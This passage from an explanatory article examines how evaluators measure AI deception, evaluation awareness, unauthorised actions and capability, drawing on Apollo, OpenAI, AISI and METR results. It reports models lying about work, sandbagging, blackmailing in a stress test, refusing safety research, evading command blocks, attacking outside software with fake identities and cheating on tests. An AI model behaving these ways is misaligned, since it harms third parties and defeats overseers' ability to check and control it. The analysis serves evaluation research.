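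Apollo later reported that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Those two figures can reasonably be compared. GPT-5.5 looks better than GPT-5 if the 29% is compared with 57%, and worse if it is compared with 2.1%, but the task and rule may have changed too much for either comparison.

### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI had also measured deception, using an AI monitor to read the models' chains of thought in conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use. According to the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, OpenAI found deceptive reasoning in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from GPT-5's reasoning version.

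| Measure | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo: covert actions in 24 test environments (revised) | 5.12% | 2.46% |
| OpenAI: deceptive reasoning in ordinary conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% |

Apollo designed its environments to give models a reason to deceive, while OpenAI sampled everyday conversations. There was no reason to expect their rates to match, so the match doesn't confirm OpenAI's numbers. Under Apollo's earlier definition, GPT-5's covert-action rate would have been more than twice OpenAI's figure.

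The agreement on the relative difference is more informative. GPT-5's rate was about half of o3's in both evaluations, although they used different cases and measured different things. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-5 deceived less often than o3. GPT-5 may instead have written down less of its deceptive reasoning, which would explain OpenAI's result but not so easily Apollo's.

OpenAI's monitor also made errors. Its *precision* was 81%, meaning that 81% of the responses it flagged were deceptive, and it caught 84% of all deceptive responses. For GPT-5, the false alarms and missed cases nearly cancel out, because 2.1% × 0.81 / 0.84 is about 2.0%. But precision falls when deception is rarer, even if the monitor is just as good at distinguishing deceptive responses from honest ones. If the 81% applied to o3's responses, the monitor wrongly flagged about 1% of the honest ones. At the same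 error rates, GPT-5's true deception rate would be about 1.4%, and the gap between the models would be larger than the gap between their flagged rates.

In the later system card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI added tests for two behaviours that its earlier research had classed as deceptive: asking for unnecessary confirmations, and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. A model that asks "Shall I go ahead?" when it doesn't need to hasn't necessarily said anything false. A total that included these behaviours could not be compared with the 2.1% for GPT-5.

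### When a model suspects a test

A low deception rate is less reassuring if the model knew it was being tested. *Evaluation awareness* means that a model recognises, or appears to recognise, that it is in a test. The glossary in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) adds that the model may change its behaviour as a result.

Apollo measured two versions of this in GPT-5. The broad version, *grader awareness*, covers any reasoning about the environment's purpose or which behaviours it rewards. The narrow version covers only reasoning that the environment is testing the model's alignment, honesty or ethics. o3 classified each run from GPT-5's reasoning, and a single remark was enough to count a run as aware. Under the broad definition, 48.0% of runs counted as aware, compared with 14.4% under the narrow one.

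A report that GPT-5 "knew it was being tested" could be based on nearly half the runs or on one in seven, depending on the definition. The two definitions also have different implications for behaviour. A student who thinks about what the examiner wants isn't necessarily suspicious, but one who realises that the examiner has left the answers in view to catch cheats may behave better than usual. Neither definition counts suspicion that the model doesn't write down.

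In the original system card, Apollo reported that GPT-5 was less likely to take covert actions in runs where it showed evaluation awareness. This suggested that the model behaved well because it had noticed the test. After improving its graders, Apollo concluded that differences between environments explained the pattern.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model does 100 runs each of a coding task and an ethics task. It suspects a test in 10 of the coding runs and 50 of the ethics runs. It acts covertly in 50% of coding runs and 2% of ethics runs, whether or not it suspects a test. Across both tasks, the model acts covertly in 10% of suspicious runs and 33% of the others. Suspicion therefore appears to make the model more honest, although it has no effect in either task.

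Impossible Coding Task resembled the invented coding task. GPT-5 rarely suspected an alignment test there, and under the old definition it acted covertly in 57% of runs. When Apollo tightened the definition, most of those actions no longer counted as covert, and the overall correlation between suspecting a test and acting covertly weakened to −0.051 across 3,110 samples. Within most environments, Apollo found no significant relationship. In one, the correlation was positive (0.271), because GPT-5 tended to reason more deeply about the ethical conflict when it went on to break the rule. Apollo no longer regards the correlation as clear evidence that awareness made GPT-5 more honest, but it can't rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in tests than elsewhere.

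Changing what counted as deception in one environment therefore also affected a conclusion about whether awareness of a test changes a model's behaviour.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra

Apollo's tests of later models also found low rates of misbehaviour alongside high rates of awareness of being tested. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test, by giving it reason to think that high scores might lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge or cancel its release. GPT-5.5 still answered everything correctly on two versions of one test and scored 99.6% on another. But it showed at least moderate signs of suspecting an alignment test in 52% of the runs with this incentive and in none without it.

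The information that gave GPT-5.5 a reason to sandbag also seems to have made it suspicious. This makes such tests hard to design, because removing the incentive would also remove the temptation being studied. OpenAI says in its playbook that it doesn't try to resolve how outsiders should evaluate claims about what models tend to do, as opposed to what they can do.

Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra and could read its chain of thought on two of those days. In one of six environments, Astra did simulated research on the welfare of AI models. It falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs.

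Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would cause harm. Apollo would have expected about 34 at a rate of 0.17%. This is some evidence that the 17 cases were not random slips, although a prompt about harm might also make a model label more carefully.

Astra's rate of 0.17% is far below 36%, but Apollo doesn't regard rates that low as substantial evidence of either alignment or misalignment. The evaluation was short, and Astra showed evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. The comparison figure of 27.7% is for GPT-5.5, because Apollo couldn't read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. So nobody outside OpenAI can check whether Astra showed more evaluation awareness than Sol, the model it appears to have greatly improved on.

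OpenAI tries to identify when a model's awareness of grading, reward or monitoring matters. It calls any written reasoning about these *verbalized metagaming*. *Oversight gaming* is the narrower case in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the intended meaning of the test result. Oversight gaming is closer to what readers want to know, but harder to grade. Another OpenAI model judges whether it occurred by reading the chain of thought, and OpenAI acknowledges that this judgement doesn't establish what caused the behaviour.

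A simpler check is to leave out the runs in which a model showed suspicion. OpenAI did this with simulated coding work and found that Astra still had about 57% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This check helps only to the extent that models write down their suspicions, and OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

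### Reading intent into behaviour

Some researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt that tests like these have shown scheming at all. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares the tests to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would learn to use sentences. After studying recordings of the training, he found that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting Nim. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs, mostly repetitions of "give", "orange", "eat" and "me". He might have learned only that someone would give him an orange if he kept signing.

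Summerfield and colleagues think that researchers who study AI scheming have made similar mistakes, including relying on anecdotes, leaving out control conditions and describing behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires without good reason. They criticise the evidence but consider scheming a risk worth studying.

One of their anecdotes is also one of Apollo's examples of strategic deception. During tests before its release in 2023, GPT-4 told a worker on the website TaskRabbit that it was blind, to get the worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had browsed the web for the model. The prompts aren't public, so outsiders can't check whether the researcher also encouraged the lie.

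Sometimes the definition assumes intent. In a study of models playing chess against a strong computer program, o3 tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as hacking. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, though such moves could also result from poor play.

In a study of sandbagging, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics, and the models did. A model that tries to follow instructions would be expected to do the same. Other tests give a model two conflicting goals, such as finishing a task and letting someone shut it down, and measure how often it resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest trying the same conflict with a harmless story. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that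 another is better, might waver in much the same way, but its behavior would not cause alarm.

As a control for the refrigerator test, a tester could give GPT-5 an equally forceful goal that it could reach only by misreporting something trivial. If it misreported just as often, the 21% would be better evidence of how GPT-5 responds to forceful prompts than of its attitude to auditors.

Summerfield and colleagues also object to some claims about evaluation awareness, such as one study's conclusion that models often know when they are being tested. The study's evidence was that models could tell better than chance whether a transcript came from a test. But an image classifier can tell indoor from outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. Apollo's measure is less open to this objection because it is based on remarks about the model's current situation, though it still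 relies on taking those remarks at face value.

### Why deception is hard to label

Smith and colleagues reached similar doubts when they set out to evaluate *deception detectors*, methods that would reveal when a model is being strategically deceptive, perhaps from its internal activity. To test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that the field doesn't yet have enough.

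Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet, then go out and play. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. Watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical would help show which.

It can be hard to tell whether a model intends to deceive. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have been planning to fool the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people, but the loan decisions would be equally unfair either way.

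Testers often use fictional scenarios to get models to lie, but a model may treat the scenario as a request to role-play a dishonest character. Prompts can also change what a model believes. This is a problem for MASK, because a model that contradicts its earlier answer under pressure may have been persuaded by the new prompt, in which case it is saying what it currently believes.

Testers could avoid some of these problems by labelling falsehoods instead of deception, but they would still need to know what the model believes. Smith and colleagues think labels based on chains of thought are sound for current models, but they don't expect such labels to be a complete solution in future. They are more hopeful about varying the scenario, for example by changing what the model has reason to believe and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

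### What evaluators say in reply

Some of the researchers criticised think the criticism is too broad. "The criticisms don't apply across the board," says Sören Mindermann in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. He co-wrote an Anthropic study in which models blackmailed a fictional employee to avoid being replaced. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, also objects to being grouped with weaker work. He led a study in which models changed their behaviour to avoid retraining, and the AISI paper itself credits that study with a strong control condition.

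The blackmail study's lead author, Aengus Lynch, doesn't deny that his team steered the models. When a model tried to email the chief executive, the team added to the scenario that he was on a plane, and they kept closing off options until the harmful one was the most effective. But nobody told the models to blackmail anyone, and they could always have accepted being replaced. His colleague Evan Hubinger adds that the team was open about this being a stress test, not normal use.

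This is a good defence of the claim that models can behave this way. It doesn't show how often they would do so without the pressure, which Lynch's team wasn't trying to find out. Some critics therefore think "scheming" is the wrong word. Harry Mayne, a researcher at Oxford, says that "scheming requires intent" and that a model must be acting of its own volition.

Whether a model intends to deceive matters less to an auditor who relies on a temperature reading than to a developer choosing a remedy. Smith and colleagues point out that developers can measure a habit such as flattery and train it away. A strategically deceptive model may detect the measurement and behave well until it ends.

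Evaluators can investigate intent without settling what a model is like inside. They can check whether it deceives more when it has more to gain, less when the listener already knows the truth, and differently when it thinks nobody is watching. Even an alarming transcript can't show any of these patterns on its own.

### How well the studies measure deception

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that might help AI escape human control, examining how far the studies support their claims. Three team members rated each study on whether it measured the intended property, covered all of that property, and was likely to apply outside the laboratory.

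Seven of the assessments concerned strategic deception. Construct validity was rated reasonable in two of them, a reason for caution in four and insufficient in one. The sandbagging study in which models were following instructions was rated insufficient, and Greenblatt's study was one of the two rated reasonable. Both ratings are consistent with the AISI criticism. No study of any property was rated well on whether its results would apply in real use.

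The team judged strategic deception "weakly plausible" overall, which describes the quality and direction of the evidence rather than the probability that models deceive. The ratings required much judgement, and the raters had partly shared an AI-generated list of possible problems with each study. The evidence also stops at mid-2025, well before GPT-5.5 and Astra.

The verdict on *situational awareness*, a model's ability to know and use facts about itself and its circumstances, was "weakly implausible". This does not necessarily contradict Apollo's finding that Astra suspected a test in about half of its runs at the maximum setting, because the review covered older models and a much broader ability, while Apollo counted runs in which the model wrote that it might be in a test. The verdict was also unusually sensitive to how the team scored the studies. It became "highly implausible" under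 stricter scoring and could become "weakly plausible" under more generous scoring.

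## Unauthorised action: what counts as leaving the permitted scope

A model can be honest about its work and still do something nobody allowed. Its *authorised scope* is the set of systems it may use and actions it may take in a task. Graders can usually see from a log which systems a model accessed, so they have to guess less about its beliefs than when they grade deception. But they also have to know the limits of its permission, which testers often state only in part.

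### Where permission ends

Suppose a company hires a security tester to break into its payroll server. Her contract covers that server and excludes the email server, but doesn't mention the firm that supplies the payroll software. She may read that firm's public manual, but she may not break into its computers, even if they offer the easiest way in, because the company has no right to permit that. Some actions the contract doesn't mention are therefore allowed and others aren't, and clients expect a competent tester to know which.

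Evaluators can count violations differently even when an action is explicitly banned. In one of OpenAI's tests, one model blocks another's command as unsafe and tells it not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Most of Sol's violations were retries of much the same command, and it exploited a gap in the blocking system in only 0.3% of runs. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Sol's rate as 0.29%, which appears to cover only those exploits.

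Actions that the user's instructions don't mention are harder to classify. OpenAI replayed past tasks from Codex, its coding agent, to see what Astra would do. In one, a user asked why some notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The user had neither allowed nor forbidden this, and OpenAI classed it as serious misbehaviour. OpenAI thinks that misbehaviour in coding often comes from models treating an action as allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited it.

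Permission can also be narrower than it looks. In July 2026 AISI asked several models to attack a simulated network and gave them live internet access so that they could download tools. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope. The models had permission to use the internet, but not to attack anyone on it. AISI found that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. It catalogued 19 actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

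An action can be unintended without being unauthorised. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, in which a misconfigured router gave the models an easier route to protected machines than AISI had planned. The easier route makes the result less impressive, but the machines belonged to the network the models were supposed to attack.

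### Two tests that rank the models in opposite orders

In July, OpenAI agents broke out of an internal security evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a very hard task would attack something it shouldn't. The test used the hardest problems in ExploitGym, an academic benchmark in which models attack vulnerable software to retrieve a hidden string, or flag. OpenAI planted a second flag in a *honeypot*, a service placed outside the assigned target to tempt the model. Reaching that flag took about as much work as solving one of the easier ExploitGym problems.

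OpenAI announced in September that Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48.2% of the time and Astra 0% of the time. The 48.2% is supposed to be Sol's highest rate at any reasoning effort, but the system card gives 55.4% at maximum effort, so the two figures can't describe the same runs counted in the same way. The discrepancy hardly affects the comparison with Astra, whose rate is zero in both documents.

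*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's test of whether models would attempt a *supply-chain attack*, which reaches a target indirectly by tampering with software it uses. AISI put the models into simulated security challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra sometimes tried to get malicious code into an outside project, and used fake identities to deceive the people who ran it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. GPT-5.5 never attempted an attack, though AISI tested it on fewer scenarios.

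So Astra looks much better than Sol in one test and much worse in the other.

| | OpenAI's honeypot test | AISI's supply-chain test |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Target assigned, honeypot off limits by implication | Some networks listed as in scope, internet not mentioned |
| Out-of-scope target | Service planted around the test | Outside software projects and their maintainers |
| Environment | Security benchmark with two planted services | Tool responses simulated by AI |
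| Cyber safeguards | Off | Off |
| What the headline rate counts | Substantial attack on the honeypot | Attempt to deliver malicious code |
| Number of runs | Percentages only | Five for each scenario, from a set of 100 scenarios |
| Relation to training | No training environment built to match it, but training penalised cheating elsewhere | New test based on recent real incidents |
| Astra | 0% | 29.2% |
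| Sol | 55.4% (48.2% in the announcement) | 6.3% |

Safeguards don't explain the reversal, because both testers switched them off. The wording of the permission probably doesn't either, because both tests relied on the model to infer a limit that nobody had stated.

The difference in out-of-scope targets is a more likely explanation. Attacking the honeypot would be cheating on the test, and OpenAI's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks. That training may have taught Astra not to attack test infrastructure without teaching it to avoid outsiders' systems. Attacking the outside projects may also have been easier to justify as part of the job, since Astra had identified them as software its target used. Neither test was designed to check these explanations.

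Differences in ability may also have contributed. AISI's headline rate counts only runs that reached the last stage of an attack, and many runs got stuck earlier or used up their budget. A model could get a lower rate by being worse at attacking, which might partly explain Sol's 6.3%. But inability is a poor explanation for Astra's zero on the honeypot, because without the planted flags Astra solved 42.4% of ExploitGym problems and Sol solved 30.3%.

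### Why AISI's figures for Astra differ

The Astra system card, published on 3 September, contains an earlier set of AISI results. Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions left internet access open, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly disallowed it. AISI's own account, from later that month, gives 29% for the first condition and 4 of 49 runs (8%) for the second.

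The two low figures come from different sets of scenarios. AISI wrote 100 scenarios but studied the effect of clearer instructions only on the 10 in which Astra had most often gone out of scope in early testing. In these 10, Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs under the standard wording, and in 4 of 49 after AISI added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." If the other 90 scenarios had produced no attacks under the clearer wording, the rate across the full set would have been about 4 in 500, or 0.8%. That is close to the 0.4% in the system card, given how few cases there are.

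The rise from 12% to 29% is harder to explain. In the meantime, AISI had improved the simulation by giving more tools to the AI model that played the environment, to help with details it had been getting wrong, and more chances to go back and fix its mistakes. A simulation that breaks down less often probably lets more attacks reach the end. The rule for counting attacks may also have changed. The later figure counts attempts to deliver malicious code, while the system card does not state how far an attack had to get to be among the 60.

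AISI believes that some of Astra's behaviour may have come from *simulation awareness*, since Astra often noticed signs that its surroundings weren't real. If that were the main cause, a more realistic simulation should have lowered the rate of this behaviour, but the rate more than doubled. This is weak evidence against simulation awareness being the main cause, because AISI changed several things at once.

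### When the model asks first

In 82% of runs across AISI's 10 selected scenarios, Astra asked at least once for permission before acting out of scope. Nobody was there to answer, so the harness sent its standard reply, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement." Souly and colleagues found that Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs. In some of those runs, Astra had already noted in its reasoning that the message was probably automated.

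The harness sends this reply whatever the question is, so it can't authorise anything, and Astra's outputs sometimes seemed to reflect this. Still, an employee who got the same answer to a direct question to her manager might reasonably take it as a yes. Graders would clear some of these runs if they accepted the reply as consent, but none if they required a decision by a person.

Sol and GPT-5.5 never sought approval, so a test that measured only how often models seek it would rank Astra first, although Astra also attacked most often.

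The system card reports a similar pair of figures from the earlier testing, in which Astra tried to ask in 81% of runs and sometimes (27%) went ahead after an automated reply. The difference between 27% and 44% doesn't necessarily mean that Astra had become more reckless, because proceeding after a reply isn't quite the same as treating it as permission, and AISI had revised the simulation in between.

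Clearer rules on what is permitted can also change the gap between two models. OpenAI tested models on office software with and without a policy on when to stop for the user's approval.

| Unauthorised transactions | Sol | Astra | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% | 31.2 points |
| With the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% | 3.1 points |

Astra did better both times, but most of its advantage was in cases where the model had to work out for itself that it needed approval. An outside evaluator who included the policy and a developer who left it out would both find Astra safer, but the developer would report a lead ten times as many points wide.

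### What zero cases can show

A test that finds no violations doesn't show that the true rate is zero. As with repeated attacks, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is now the model's chance of leaving its scope in each run. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

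For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Zero violations in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 1,000 runs with up to about 0.3%.

OpenAI reports its honeypot results as percentages, but one of them implies that there were at least 75 runs. Astra retrieved the real flag 1.3% of the time, and a single success in fewer than 75 runs would round to a higher figure. With exactly 75 runs, the true rate of honeypot attacks could be as high as about 4%, and this limit would be lower with more runs.

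This limit assumes that runs are independent, but repeated runs on the same problem often have the same outcome. In the extreme case, if all five runs on each of the 15 problems had to match, the 75 runs would count as only 15 observations, and the limit would be about 18%.

Even 75 independent runs are enough to show that Astra differs from Sol on this test, because a model that attacked the honeypot as often as Sol did would almost certainly attack at least once in 75 runs. But 75 runs are much less useful for ruling out rare violations. A model with a true violation rate of 0.4%, the rate AISI first found under explicit instructions, would have about a 74% chance of completing 75 runs without a violation.

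The same formula applies to AISI's 0% for GPT-5.5, and neither limit covers situations outside the test that produced it.

### Which claims conflict

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI wrote in its *Safety overview* that Astra was stronger than Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". Six days later, it clarified the evidence for this claim. The system card now states that a zero rate on the honeypot test doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use, and that the test covers only two planted services during unusually hard challenges.

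OpenAI also says it built the test with blocked commands after Astra had finished training. Its claim about the honeypot test is weaker. It says it developed that test after the Hugging Face incident and did not build training environments to target it. The updated summary still describes Astra as better at staying in scope, but refers readers to the limitations.

The two headline results are compatible. Astra can leave a planted service alone every time and still attack outside software projects in 29% of a different set of runs. The opposite rankings are also compatible, because the tests offered different opportunities for unauthorised action. A contradiction would require a result such as AISI finding many attacks when it ran OpenAI's honeypot test on the same version of Astra.

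OpenAI's general claim is harder to reconcile with AISI's results. It could mean that Astra stays in scope more often than Sol in most situations, and OpenAI has a fair amount of evidence for that. In one test where models ran into obstacles such as "access denied" errors, Sol looked for a way round them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In the replay of 54,218 Codex tasks, Sol received 73 flags for serious misbehaviour and Astra 34, although Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials. But if the claim means that Astra is better at staying in scope in every situation, AISI's test is a counterexample. A company therefore has reason to prefer Astra to Sol for office work, but reason not to prefer it for working alone on an unsolved security problem with an internet connection, at least without further safeguards.

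A stronger claim, that Astra reliably stays within its scope, would conflict with OpenAI's own results as well as AISI's, and the 19% figure is enough to rule it out.

Some of Astra's reasoning fits the explanation that it attacked AISI's projects only because it knew they were simulated, in which case it might behave well around real ones. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that attacks only what it believes to be simulated is safe only if it is good at telling simulated targets from real ones. In the July incident, Mythos 5 also described the people it was attacking as simulated, but they were real.

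### Knowing the limit and keeping to it

A model that leaves its permitted scope may have misunderstood the limit or ignored it. Clearer instructions would help if it misunderstood, but might not if it ignored the limit.

AISI tried to separate the two after the July incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, started from a summary of Mythos 5's work just before it attacked a software maintainer. They added evidence to the summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Then they let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it about the attack.

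With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With 16 edits, it still continued the attack in every run the team observed. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A developer who asked Mythos 5 about scope would have correctly concluded that it could identify the limit, while an evaluator who watched it work would have correctly concluded that it didn't stay within it.

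Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. But when the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of this comparison because it showed too much simulation awareness for them to trust its results. In the earlier supply-chain test, though, Astra sometimes attacked a target after classifying it as out of scope, so not all of its violations were misunderstandings.

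### Sabotage and refusal

A model can also depart from its instructions by doing too little. In April 2026 AISI published an evaluation of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. AISI gave four frontier models the role of coding assistant inside an AI company and asked them to help with such research. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, often refused to help, citing concerns such as the direction of the research or involvement in their own training.

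AISI reported the refusals separately from sabotage, which matters to its result. In both cases the researcher doesn't get the help she asked for, but she can ask someone else after an open refusal, whereas she ends up trusting a bad result if the model secretly weakens her experiment. A refusal may be unjustified, and a developer may want to train it away, but the model isn't using any access it wasn't given.

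Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 research tasks and does the other 70 properly. An evaluator who counts every task not done as requested would report a failure rate of 30%, and one who counts only covert interference would report 0%. Because of the refusals, the model had only 70 opportunities to sabotage work it had accepted, so the upper limit on its true sabotage rate is 3/70, or about 4.3%, instead of the 3% it would be with 100. If the model refused the tasks it most objected to, the 70 it accepted would also be the ones it had least reason to sabotage.

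AISI found no sabotage and very few refusals when it tested Astra, so this problem hardly arises for that model. The 29.2% is also an AISI result for Astra. Anyone asking AISI whether Astra acts against the wishes of the people it works for would need to specify whether they meant sabotaging a task or going too far to complete one.

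## Capability: what counts as being able to do a task

In AISI's supply-chain test, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked outside software less often than GPT-6 Astra, possibly because it was worse at attacking. To tell whether a model held back or was unable to attack, a tester has to know what it can do, and people use "can" in at least three ways.

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 tax problems in a plain chat window, and it solves 55. An accounting firm gives the same model the tax code, a calculator and time to check its work, and it solves 85. Ordinary customers describe their finances vaguely and sometimes get a refusal, so they get the right answer to only 40. A report could give any of these figures as the share of tax problems the model can solve. The 55 is what the model did in one setup, the 85 is an estimate of its best performance with the best support, and the 40 is what a typical user could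 get from it.

Someone who fears that organised criminals will use the model for tax fraud needs the figure of 85, since criminals can afford good tools. A customer thinking of dismissing her accountant needs the figure of 40. The figure of 55 is a poor guide for both, but it is useful for comparing this model with others the tester ran through the same chat window.

The figures won't always fall in this order. If the company's product includes tools the tester left out, a typical user could get better results from the model than the tester did.

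### Succeeding when it tries

Philosophers have often held that being able to do something means, roughly, that a person would do it if she tried. On this account, a sleeping pianist can still play the piano, even though she wouldn't respond to a request to play.

On one recent account, an AI model can do a task if there is some set of conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at that task. The conditions include the prompt, tools and settings. The output counts as an attempt if aiming at the task explains it better than anything else does, even if the model has no will of its own.

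A tester can check for this by changing the question. If a model answered 57 to 23 + 34 by adding the numbers, its answer should change to 58 when the tester replaces 23 with 24, and stay the same when she writes "plus" instead of the symbol. A model instructed to answer 57 to everything would also get the original sum right, but it would still answer 57 after the change to 24 and fail the check.

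Models sometimes get right answers for the wrong reasons. In 2019, Tom McCoy and colleagues studied BERT, an early Google language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied largely on a shortcut, labeling a sentence as following from another if the two shared enough words. Its performance dropped sharply on sentences chosen so that this shortcut gave the wrong answer.

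On the conditional account, a failure counts against a model's ability only if the model was trying, so refusals, deliberate mistakes and runs in which the model cheated are not evidence either way. The account also makes it much easier to show that a model can do a task than that it can't. One setup in which the model reliably succeeds is enough to show that it can, but however many setups fail, a better prompt might have worked.

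This account describes what a model would do if it tried and had the best support. It also applies to what a typical user could get, if the tester holds fixed what users can't change, such as the company's filters, and varies only what they can, such as the wording of a request.

"Some set of conditions" may be too generous, though. If the harness contains a program that solves the tax problems, the model and harness together can do the task, but the model may have contributed very little. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates a model's identity, such as its version and architecture, from its *operational context*, which covers access, settings, tools and budget. The boundary between the two is largely a matter of convention, so testers who draw it differently could disagree about what a model can do even if they agree on what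 happened in every run.

### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure of capability is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time. Length is the time a skilled person would need for the task, not the time the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. METR uses over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

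METR then fits a curve on which the chance of success, *p*, falls as the human time, *t*, rises. The curve can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half.

Small changes in the success rate on long tasks can change the horizon a lot. If *b* is 1, the formula rearranges to *h* = *t* × *p*/(1 − *p*). A model that completes 60% of eight-hour tasks has a horizon of 8 × 0.6/0.4 = 12 hours, and one that completes 90% has a horizon of 8 × 0.9/0.1 = 72 hours. A tester who reclassified three runs in ten from failures to successes would make the horizon six times as long, far beyond the length of any task in the test. METR's own fit uses tasks of all lengths and also estimates *b*, but it is sensitive in the same way.

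The rule for what counts as success can affect a result as much as the model's performance does. According to OpenAI, counting all of GPT-5.4's successes would have given a time horizon of roughly 13 hours, but METR's reviewers read the transcripts and found that some of those successes came from reward hacking. Excluding them lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

The problem was worse with GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested on the same harness. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In some intermediate submissions, Sol hid code that revealed information about a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

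| Treatment of cheating runs | Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates come from the same runs. A developer who relied on an automatic scorer would report over 270 hours, and an evaluator who followed METR's usual rule would report 11.3 hours.

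The 11.3-hour figure is the most useful for an employer, since a program that passes its tests only because the model looked at them is useless. It probably underestimates Sol's ability, because Sol might have completed some of those tasks without cheating. The figure of over 270 hours describes how well Sol could satisfy the scorer, and METR considers it far outside the range its tasks can measure.

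The conditional account supports the 71-hour estimate, because a model that is extracting the answer isn't attempting the task the tester had in mind. But excluding the runs in which Sol cheated left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the top of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. The remaining runs may also be unrepresentative. If Sol cheated mainly on tasks it couldn't otherwise do, excluding those runs makes it look more capable than it is.

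METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR writes that it didn't change any conclusions as a result.

### What testers count as cheating

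Government testers have published definitions of cheating that differ from METR's and from each other. Hamin and Edelman, of the US institute CAISI, define it as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the tester built it, so that the model solves the task in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines it as taking a shortcut that either goes beyond the task's scope or is "explicitly disallowed by the rules". AISI counts attempts, while CAISI's definition requires the model to solve the task.

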